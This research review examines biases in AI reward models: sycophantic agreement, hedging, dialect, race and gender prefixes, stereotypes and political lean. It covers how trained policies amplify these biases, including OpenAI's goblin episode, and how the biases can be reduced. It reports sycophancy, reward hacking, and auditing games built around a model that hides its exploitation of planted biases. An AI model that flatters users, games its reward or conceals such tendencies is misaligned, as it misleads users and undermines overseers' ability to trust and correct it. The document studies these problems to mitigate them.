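Users are often right, so their suggestions are evidence about the answer. Suppose that users choose the correct option 70% of the time and each of the three wrong options 10% of the time. A suggestion then multiplies the odds of the suggested option against any other by seven. A reward model should therefore switch to the user's answer if it had assigned its own answer five times the probability before the suggestion, but not if it had assigned it 20 times the probability.

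Fein and colleagues exclude questions that the reward model originally got wrong, since deferring to the user may be reasonable there. Deferring can also be reasonable when the model barely preferred the correct answer, so their target of 0% agreement with wrong suggestions is too strict unless that preference was strong. Sorting the questions by the original score gap between the correct option and the suggested one would help show whether the model used the suggestion as evidence. If it did, it should switch to the suggested option much more often when the gap was small than when it was large.

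*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly language models favored their answers before a user objected. When the objection named an alternative, most models trained beyond the base stage abandoned strongly favored answers as often as weakly favored ones. A reward model could behave differently, since it scores answers rather than responding to objections in a conversation.

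In the hedging test, the researchers added the phrase to both correct and incorrect answers, so it carried no information about correctness. A simple linear classifier could separate hedged from direct answers using the reward models' internal states, with an AUC between 0.81 and 1.00, where 0.5 means guessing. For separating agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one, the AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77. This second task is harder because it requires knowing which suggestion is true, while the first only requires noticing a phrase. A linear correction greatly reduced the hedging bias, but it did not remove harmful agreement without weakening helpful agreement or causing other problems.

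### The limits of short questions

Multiple-choice questions make correctness easy to establish, but they leave out much of what makes expressing doubt useful. A doctor may be confident about a diagnosis but unsure about the best treatment, and should express doubt only about the treatment. Adding a phrase of confidence or doubt before a one-line answer cannot test whether a reward model scores answers higher for making that distinction. Many open-ended questions also have no agreed answer against which to measure overconfidence.

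Agreement with a suggested option is likewise only one kind of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways researchers measure sycophancy in language models and notes that this research does not evaluate how people perceive the responses. The user-suggestion test does not cover praise for a poor essay, encouragement of a bad plan, or the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to roll back updates to its models, according to *Position* (2026). In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled rewrites, which used opinion questions, reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. A low rate of agreement on factual questions therefore does not necessarily predict how a reward model will score flattery, or vice versa.

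## Do reward models treat dialects and social groups differently?

Grammar, spelling and word choice can show which community a writer belongs to. If a reward model gives unusual spellings lower scores, it may mostly affect the people who use them. An answer can also state or assume something about a person's race, gender, religion or job, or take a side on a political question. Researchers often use counterfactual pairs to test whether these features affect the score, as they do for bold type or hedging.

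### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models, including some DPO models, on 1,843 non-programming pairs from RewardBench. A program rewrote the prompts and answers in African American Language, using one set of rules for grammar and another for spellings that reflect pronunciation. The labels stayed the same, so a reward model unaffected by dialect would have been equally accurate on the original and rewritten pairs.

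All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten pairs, by four percentage points on average and by seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one pair, the rules turned "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One DPO model favoured a refusal in the original version but an answer that gave out a PIN in the rewritten one.

The researchers also compared the scores of the two versions of each answer, and every model scored the mainstream version higher on average, with a Cohen's d of 0.44 to 1.03. If d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, as is common for paired data, the mainstream version scored higher in roughly 67 to 85% of pairs. The models favoured mainstream answers even when the prompt was in African American Language. The study did not include ArmoRM or any Skywork model, but FsfairX,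 whose frozen layers ArmoRM uses, had a d of 0.71.

The rewriting rules themselves could explain much of this. Speakers of the dialect rated text produced by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One rewritten answer contains "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model may treat as a typing error. Spelling mistakes lowered the scores of a Skywork-V2 model in a test described earlier.

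Results on human-written text support this explanation. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 texts in the dialect, mostly tweets, and human translations of them into mainstream English. Six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the original, and two showed no significant preference. However, these texts had no prompts and don't much resemble a chat assistant's answers. Chat answers written in both varieties by speakers of the dialect would be a better test.

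It is also unclear whether scoring mainstream answers higher is an error. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less desirable than one that did not. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because refusing to reveal someone's PIN is the better answer in either dialect.

### Answers that state a race or gender

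In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) placed a short sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." before an answer. They trained their own reward models, starting from seven language models. The data included pairs of Reddit comments, where upvotes determined which comment counted as preferred, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Unlike an ordinary reward model, these models read both answers together and scored each possible order.

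In one test, a model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice compared answers that were identical except for their introductions. It favoured "I am a woman." over no introduction in 98.8% of cases and over "I am a man." in 90.5%.

This preference affects the model's accuracy when one answer is better than the other. The model was 79% accurate without introductions. Accuracy rose to 85% when the better answer began with "I am a woman." and the worse one with "I am a man.", and fell to 70% when the researchers swapped the two sentences. By the rough calculation used earlier for RM-Bench, the choice of introduction shifts the score difference about a third as much as answer quality does.

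The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit data favoured women over men and usually favoured "black" over "hispanic" and "hispanic" over "white". They also favoured any of these introductions over none. Models trained on HH-RLHF favoured answers without an introduction and tended to favour "white" over "black", although the results for race were noisier. The researchers left the smallest of the seven language models out of this analysis because its accuracy was low. The other six had different preferences before training but similar ones after training on the Reddit data. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data, whereas the preferences for words about agency or communion discussed earlier came from the base model.

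Reddit users often mention who they are when they give advice, and an introduction may signal relevant experience. A language model wrote the answers in HH-RLHF, so the same sentence looks out of place there. This could explain why introductions help in one dataset and hurt in the other, but not why "woman" scores higher than "man". Counting such phrases in the preferred and rejected comments would show whether the reward models learned an imbalance in the data.

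### Stereotypes about the people described

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, examined how reward models score text about social groups. They tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 policies scored through their implicit rewards. They studied five of the dedicated models closely, including ArmoRM, the Llama-based Skywork model (version 0.2) and INF-ORM-70B. The five are not independent, because INF-ORM-70B was trained on data derived from Skywork's.

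Their main source was StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with three possible continuations each. For the context "My professor is a Hispanic man", for example, the stereotypical continuation is "He came here illegally", the anti-stereotypical one is "He is a legal citizen", and the unrelated one is "The knee was bruised". The researchers used the contexts as prompts and the continuations as answers. This gave them 2,123 pairs with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical answer, and another 2,123 with a stereotypical and an unrelated answer.

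If a model favours the anti-stereotypical answer in a share $p$ of the pairs, the paper reports the log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which are zero when the model favours each kind equally often. The table converts the log-odds back to percentages. The last column shows how often the model favoured a stereotypical but relevant answer over an unrelated one.

| Reward model | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | All pairs | Relevant beats unrelated |
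|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% | 49% | 87% |
| ArmoRM | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% | 46% | 87% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% | 47% | 91% |
| InternLM2-7B | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% | 59% | 44% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 45% | 95% |

The Skywork model favours the stereotype in almost two thirds of the gender pairs but the anti-stereotype in most of the race and religion pairs. These tendencies cancel out in the average, so the model looks neutral over all pairs, favouring the stereotype in 49% of them. The same could happen within a category, for instance if a model avoided stereotypes about one ethnic group and favoured them about another.

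The evidence is strongest for gender and profession. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 significantly favoured occupational ones, while none significantly favoured the anti-stereotype in either category. For race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype. The religion results are based on only 78 pairs, and of the five models, only InternLM2-7B showed a statistically significant preference.

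Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotyping but not stereotyping by gender and occupation. The difference may instead reflect how hostile the stereotypes are. Calling a professor an illegal immigrant is an insult, and a reward model trained to penalise insults would reject it even if it had learned nothing about stereotypes. Human ratings of how offensive each continuation is would help distinguish the two explanations.

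### Pronouns and the wording of the task

The researchers used a second dataset, Winogender, to test pronouns. Its sentences take the form "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash", with "she" and "they" as alternatives. They used the text before the pronoun as the prompt and the rest as the answer. Neither "he" nor "she" is more correct, so the test only measures whether a model scores one higher. The Skywork model scored the male version higher in 73% of 240 pairs, Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%, and ArmoRM scored each higher about equally often.

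ArmoRM therefore has the most balanced result of the five on Winogender and the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. These results are compatible, because a model that favoured "he" for technicians and "she" for nurses could look balanced across all occupations. But ArmoRM more likely looks balanced because pronouns barely affect its score, since its score differences were about as small as the numerical noise from rerunning the same test.

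Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn that some of their results depend on how they posed the task. When they added an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence, InternLM2-7B favoured the relevant answer over the unrelated one in 87% of pairs instead of 44%. It also switched from favouring anti-stereotypes overall to favouring stereotypes. The paper's claim that some models avoid stereotypes even when this makes their choices less relevant is therefore weak for this model. The five models' preferences on gender, profession and race kept their direction wherever they differed from zero. On Winogender, a similar instruction reduced the Skywork model's preference for male versions from 73% to 61%.

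Results on a test of moral judgement changed even more with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt was "Is the following action morally acceptable", INF-ORM-70B scored the acceptable action above the unacceptable one in only 39% of properly matched pairs. When the prompt instead asked for a description of an acceptable action, the figure was 99.6%.

### Benchmark scores and stereotypes

The researchers compared these results with RewardBench scores for 24 of the 27 models. The Spearman correlation between the benchmark score and avoidance of stereotypes was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender. The correlation for gender was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it seems to come from mixing two kinds of model. The policies trained on preferences were close to neutral, while the dedicated reward models favoured gender stereotypes whether they ranked high or low.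 Among the dedicated reward models alone, the correlation was 0.18.

The correlations for race and religion were significant, but they disappeared when the researchers compared only reward models from the same base model family. This suggests that choosing a higher-ranked reward model from the same family would not reduce racial or religious stereotyping. The base model may explain the original correlations, but so may the preference data, since developers who use the same base model often use similar data.

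### Political statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a reward model to recognise truth also gives it a political lean. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

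The researchers then trained new reward models on four datasets of true and false statements, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They used three sizes of base model, and the reward models favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset.

A regression estimated the size of the preference by topic. Its general and topic-specific coefficients together show that the three existing models scored left-leaning statements about 1.4 points higher on climate change, but right-leaning ones about 0.1 points higher on taxation. The differences were much smaller for the models trained on truth. They favoured left-leaning statements most on labour unions, by 0.23 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a 56% chance that the left-leaning statement is preferred. On the death penalty, they scored right-leaning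 statements 0.15 points higher.

Political content in the training data is an unlikely cause, because the researchers found very little and removed it. They also tested whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a reward model could learn to penalise both. The researchers trained a simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the everyday facts, which language models had written, but not for the other three datasets. Shared vocabulary is therefore an unlikely explanation for those three, though the classifier could not detect differences in tone.

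Factual accuracy may also explain part of the lean. Some political statements make factual claims, and a reward model trained on science should favour an accurate claim about the climate whichever side makes it. Separating these claims from statements of value would show how much of the lean is political.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted seven reward models' scores for possible answers to opinion surveys into probabilities and compared these with the answers of different groups of Americans. The models matched people from the South with less formal education best and generally matched groups with more extreme political views worse, a pattern that does not fit a simple left-wing bias.

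This measure may partly reflect how divided each group is. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, its probabilities will be almost equal and will resemble the answers of a group whose members disagree widely, even if the model favours none of that group's opinions.

### Do the differences reach trained policies?

A reward model's preference between two kinds of answer can affect a policy only if the policy produces both kinds. Chat assistants seldom begin with "I am a woman", so a reward for that sentence may never influence training. A penalty on answers in a dialect matters only if the policy sometimes uses that dialect. Lower reward model accuracy on prompts in the dialect could matter more, because it affects which ordinary answers the policy learns to give people who write in the dialect.

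The studies by Mire, Kumar, Fulay, Elle, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured the scores that reward models gave but did not use those models to train policies. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models shifted politically to the left during fine-tuning. A left-leaning reward could have caused this, but fine-tuning also involves other data and training steps.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race (black or white) or gender, and used the pairs for which the difference should not change the answer. They then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with a Skywork-V2 reward model. The reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

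That difference alone would not change the policy. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt, so subtracting a point from every answer to a prompt about a woman has no effect. The policy learns to treat groups differently only if the ranking of the answers depends on the group, for instance if a warm tone scores best on prompts about women and a direct list scores best on prompts about men.

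This seems to have happened. Over 1,000 training steps, the reward model rated the policy's answers as increasingly helpful, but the policy's yes-or-no decisions differed more between groups. LLM judges also found greater differences in advice, tone and assumptions about people's abilities. To test the reward model's role, the researchers took answers written for one group, changed the words that named the group, and scored them against answers written for the other. The two sets scored almost the same before training. Afterwards, the reward model gave higher scores to answers the policy had written for the group named in the prompt.

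The starting policy may have exaggerated the change. The researchers had first tuned it on conversations that never mentioned people, and it treated groups alike partly because its answers were unhelpful. As the policy learned to use more details from the prompt, it could have begun treating groups differently under any reward model, and the researchers did not test one that was insensitive to race and gender. However, four modified training methods reached similar rewards with smaller differences between groups, so the policy did not need such large differences to earn a high reward. None of the four methods kept the differences as small as they were at the start.

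## What happens to a language model trained on a biased reward?

In the earlier example of 100 doubtful preference pairs, annotators chose the longer answer 65 times, and the reward model learned to add 0.62 points for length. A policy trained on that reward can favour longer answers far more than the annotators did. How much more depends largely on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point.

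### From 65 to 35 to almost 500 to 1

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt, a longer and a shorter one of equal quality, and starts out giving each half the time. Let $p$ be the probability of the longer answer after training and $w$ the points for length. The ideal solution given earlier multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds of the longer answer become

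$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{w/\beta}=\left(\frac{65}{35}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

| β | Odds of the longer answer | Share of longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 490 to 1 | 99.8% |

When β is 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' split. Developers often choose much smaller values, and the experiments below include values from 0.1 to 0.001. A value of β means little without the scale of the scores, because dividing both β and the scores by ten leaves the policy unchanged.

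The policy can still favour the longer answer when the shorter one is modestly better. If the reward model gives the shorter answer an extra half point for quality, the longer answer still leads by 0.12 points, and with β at 0.1 the policy favours it by 3.3 to 1.

Training can also make a rare feature common. If one answer in a thousand contains a certain phrase and the phrase adds 0.62 points to the reward, the ideal policy at a β of 0.1 uses it in about a third of its answers. Best-of-N cannot do this, because it only selects from answers the policy has already written. With 16 candidates, the phrase would appear in at most 1.6% of the selected answers. But best-of-N has a strong effect on common features, even if the bonus is tiny. If half of all answers are long and nothing else affects the score, the best of 16 is long in all but about one case in 65,000.

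The 490 to 1 ratio describes the ideal solution, and real training usually stops before reaching it. Real policies can also produce answers of many lengths, up to some limit, and a reward model may stop rewarding length well before that limit or begin to penalise it. The score also includes other terms, so 0.62 points for length will rarely change which of two answers scores higher if they differ by several points in correctness.

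### How much of the reward came from length

*A Long Way to Go*, the 2023 paper that introduced a reward based on length alone, also measured how much of the policies' gain in reward came from writing longer answers. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three datasets, using PPO with β = 0.04. They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token bins, and compared average rewards within each bin. An improvement within a bin cannot come from a large change in length, so they attributed the rest of the gain to the shift towards longer answers.

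| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred in the data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 98% |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 47% |
| RLCD | Prompts that told a model to write good or bad answers | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 73% |

On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points, of which only 0.02 came from improvements at a given length. The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, by 55.7% to 44.3%. A reward model that could detect only length would learn a weight of just 0.23 from that split. But across eight answers to the same question, the actual reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers traced this to how the model learned. On most training pairs, its score differences stayed close to zero. Where the difference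 was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, whether or not the label favoured it.

The 98% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Tripling β to 0.12 kept the policy closer to its starting point and made the comparison easier. Length then accounted for 85% of a much smaller gain. Length may have accounted for a smaller share on Stack Exchange because the answers were already close to the length limit. The method also attributes to length the effects of everything that comes with it, including extra information that readers may want.

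The stronger penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120 but hardly changed answer length on the other two datasets.

For the length-only experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with

$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $L$ a target length. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained policies with the starting ones. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the reward model won 58% of comparisons and the one trained on length won 56%. The figures were 58% and 59% on Stack Exchange, and 63% and 64% on RLCD.

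The simulated annotators may favour length, but this can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to write something more descriptive. Without the penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%.

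These results come from reward models that are weak by current standards. Several newer ones penalise length in some tests, so a policy trained on them might gain little from writing longer responses.

### Several rounds of training

The use of formatting grows in the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with reward models to which they had added a preference for bold type, lists or both. In one experiment, a Llama 3 chat model wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. All the resulting policies used more bold type and lists than the original model, even the one whose reward model was trained on preference data with both formats removed.

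A second experiment compared training in a single pass with training in three rounds. For the single pass, the starting policy wrote the answers to all 60,000 prompts. For the three rounds, the researchers split the prompts into sets of 20,000, and the policy answered each new set after training on the previous one. After one round, this policy used bold type and lists about as often as the single-pass policy did after training on all 60,000 prompts. By the end, it used them considerably more often. A policy trained with PPO, which scores new answers throughout training, also came to use them more often than the single-pass policy.

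Zhang and colleagues conclude that a policy exploits a reward model's biases more efficiently when it keeps producing new answers for scoring, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of fresh answers from that of a weaker penalty. They reset the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty no longer counted how far the policy had already moved. In the two-answer example, each round then multiplies the odds by $e^{w/\beta}$ again, taking them from 490 to 1 after one round to more than 100 million to 1 after three. The PPO run also used a weaker penalty than DPO, with β starting at 0.01 rather than 0.1.

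### Why averaging several reward models does not remove a shared bias

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* using T5, an older family of Google language models. They pretrained five copies from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

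The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. A policy trained on one reward model can therefore exploit errors that another would not make.

Averaging the scores of several reward models helped with errors of this kind. In best-of-N selection of Reddit summaries, summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five pretrained separately raised it to 90%.

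Averaging the scores of five reward models did not help when all five made the same error. As a chat assistant was trained on human preference data, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. The policy trained on the averaged score shifted as far toward lists as the policies trained on three of the five individual models. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post.

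Suppose five reward models add 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66 points for a longer answer. Averaging their scores still leaves a bonus of 0.62. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, which subtracts the standard deviation of the five scores from their average, so that answers whose scores vary more are rated lower. Here the scores vary little, so the bonus falls only to 0.59.

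The researchers suspect that the policy starts producing outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. The lists fit this explanation, since the data show no obvious bias toward them. All five models learned from the same preference pairs and from samples of the same web text, so their errors were not independent to begin with.

Reward models can also share errors when they are trained on judgements of individual texts rather than comparisons. For one task, the researchers trained reward models on judgements of whether a text follows from its source, then used them to train policies to write more factual news summaries. The policies responded by writing shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Such summaries make fewer claims that could be wrong, and all five reward models rewarded them.

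An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward model can also miss the damage. A larger reward model trained on those preferences showed less over-optimisation than an LLM judge not trained on them. In some cases, the judge's verdicts showed policies getting worse as they moved further from their starting point, while the larger reward model's scores did not.

### A word that spread through ChatGPT

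Developers rarely publish how a reward affected a product, but OpenAI did in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its verbal habits. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors.

A later investigation found the words concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. That percentage counts datasets, not pairs of answers, so it isn't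 comparable with the preference rates in the counterfactual tests.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to the habit transferring and later training reinforcing it. Text the model generated was used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor.

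OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, to suppress these mentions.

In this case, a reward signal favoured a word that nobody had asked for, but OpenAI does not say whether it trained that signal on preference comparisons. A language model prompted to judge responses against a description of the desired personality could make the same mistake. OpenAI also reports no training run that removed only this reward, so the evidence that the reward caused the increase comes from the audit and the timing. These agree well, at least for the increase under the Nerdy instructions.

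### When the policy writes its own preference data

In many RLHF pipelines, annotators compare answers written by the policy being trained, so any link between style and quality in those answers enters the preference data. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy to write two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you". One kind was accurate and safe and repeatedly used the word "AI", while the other was unhelpful or harmful and avoided that word.

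The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. In 41.2% of the pairs only the chosen answer contained the keyword, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. But when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time, so a preference for the keyword itself does not explain the imbalance. Human participants who judged answers to 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% to 1.3%.

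A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels then scored pairs of new answers with similar content. It preferred the answer with the keyword in 76.9% of the pairs and scored it 0.61 points higher on average. Four external reward models, including a Skywork-V2 model, preferred the answer with the keyword in only 12.9 to 30.3% of the pairs. The preference therefore came from the training data, not from a general tendency of reward models to favor the word.

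Training the policy on this reward, with β at 0.001, raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to almost 100%. DPO had the same effect, and best-of-16 selection raised the share to 60%. The researchers also planted nine other habits in place of the keyword, such as promoting Tesla or praising military strength, and best-of-N selection amplified all of them.

Much of this increase would occur with an unbiased reward model, because the answers without the keyword were often harmful and any competent reward model would score them low. Even the external models, which scored answers with the keyword lower when content was similar, made the keyword more common when they were used to select among the policy's own answers. The Skywork model gave answers with the keyword an average score of −6.3 and answers without it −37.4.

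To isolate the reward model's effect, Hahm and colleagues used two smaller policies in which the keyword was unrelated to quality. They trained a new reward model from each policy on the biased preference pairs, then trained the policy on that model's scores. When each policy's answers were at their best, the keyword's share had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are much smaller than the rise to 100%, and a better estimate of the biased reward's own effect. Mixing only 5% of the biased pairs into HH-RLHF was enough for best-of-N to amplify the keyword about as much as with the original dataset.

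The effect also depended on how strongly the keyword was linked to better answers in the policy's writing. Best-of-16 raised the keyword's share from 11.0% to 33.2% when answers containing it were only slightly better, but did not raise it when they were no better. Averaging again did not help, as a reward model made by averaging the parameters of several others preferred the keyword in 96.8% of pairs, more than the single model did.

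The researchers deliberately created the link between keyword and quality, though the word "tampering" may suggest that the policy was trying to influence its own training. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training, but weaker ones seem likely. For example, if a policy used headings in its careful answers but not in its careless ones, annotators would see the same kind of pairs, and their labels would not show that the headings were incidental.

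### Looking for the biases in the trained model

OpenAI noticed the goblins because the word is odd. A slight increase in hedging or praise would be harder to spot, and an outsider usually has only the finished policy to examine. Auditing games test how well people can find such hidden tendencies. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes games, including one by Marks and colleagues in 2025, in which teams had to uncover a model's hidden tendency to exploit 52 reward-model biases. Some teams failed even after tens of hours.

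The experimenters chose these 52 biases and trained them into the model, so 52 is not an estimate of how many biases a deployed reward model has. The games measure how hard it is to find biases known to be present.

*Diff Mining* proposes a cheaper first step for such an audit, which requires the model from before the training in question. Both models read the same ordinary text, and at each position a program subtracts the earlier model's score for every possible next token from the later model's:

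$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{after}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

Here $\ell^v(x)$ is the score for token $v$ after the text $x$, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The program lists the tokens that gained most at each position and counts how often each one appears on these lists. A habit can show up in these counts even if the text is unrelated to it. In a model with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases, without anyone specifying what to look for. The other biases left no recognisable trace among those tokens, and a bias towards longer answers or a more confident tone may have no characteristic token.

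## How can these biases be reduced?

Developers can reduce these biases by changing the preference pairs, the design of the reward model, or the scores and internal states of a finished model. The first two options require new training, which is expensive but may teach the model to judge quality itself instead of relying on stylistic features as a shortcut. Corrections to a finished model cost little, but they can't teach it to recognise errors it has always missed.

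### Pairs that contradict the shortcut

In the earlier example of 100 doubtful pairs, the longer answer won 65 times and the reward model learned a weight of 0.62 on length. Adding 30 pairs in which the shorter answer wins would bring the best-fitting weight to zero. Adding 100 would make the model favor shorter answers, because the shorter answer would then win 135 of 200 pairs and the weight would be $\ln(65/135)$, or about −0.73.

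Skywork's first dataset includes counterexamples from OffsetBias, pairs in which the rejected answer is well written but wrong. According to Huang and colleagues, OffsetBias identified six types of bias in judge models and used language models to generate data to counter them. A strong reward model can learn to check facts from these pairs, but a weak one that can't detect the errors can fit them only by penalising good writing.

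In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimated how each pair in the Skywork version 0.2 data affects a reward model's results on RM-Bench. They estimated that, in every category except code, giving the OffsetBias pairs more weight would on average worsen results on Easy, where style favours the correct answer, and improve them on Hard, where style favours the wrong one. A weaker preference for style would produce this pattern. The estimate comes from a model trained on the whole mixture, so testing it would still require a training run without the OffsetBias pairs.

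*RewardExplainer* starts from the biases of a particular reward model. The researchers trained a language model to describe what raises a reward model's scores, applied it to 50 pairs of answers and found six suspicious features, including padding, prestigious wording and repetition of the user's details. They then used GPT-4o to add these features to rejected answers, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and vagueness, and fine-tuned three reward models on the modified data. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

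| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 1.7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

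Ordinary data alone produced more than half of each model's gain on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the gain in the two older models. The Skywork model, whose training data had already been extensively filtered, improved by about a point at most. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, rose or fell by less than two points.

One of the six habits is giving precise ranges of uncertainty. A reward model trained against this habit may also give lower scores to answers whose uncertainty is justified.

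### Pairs labelled as ties

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds training pairs that include answers written for other prompts. If the question is about exercise, an answer about exercise beats an answer about tax law, whichever is longer. Two answers about tax law tie, because neither addresses the question. In these added pairs, relevance to the question predicts the label, while length, layout and tone do not. *RRM* calls the approach causal because it aims to separate what depends on the prompt from what merely accompanies good answers.

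Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a given question, such as accuracy. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities, which produces pairs with a clear winner. Other pairs differ mainly in incidental features and are labeled as ties. The pairs with a winner teach the reward model to respond to quality, and the ties teach it to ignore incidental features. Developers do not have to list these features in advance.

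Ties are safer than counterexamples in that adding too many can't create a penalty on length. Suppose a developer adds 100 tied pairs whose answers differ in length. Each tie counts as half a win for the longer answer, which then has 115 wins out of 200, and the best-fitting weight falls from 0.62 to about 0.30. More ties bring the weight closer to zero but never below it. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Moya and colleagues (2026) that, in a simplified model, tied pairs differing only in spurious features reduce reliance on those features without harming what the model learns about relevant ones. The proof assumes that the tied answers are equally good, but answers rewritten by a language model may not be.

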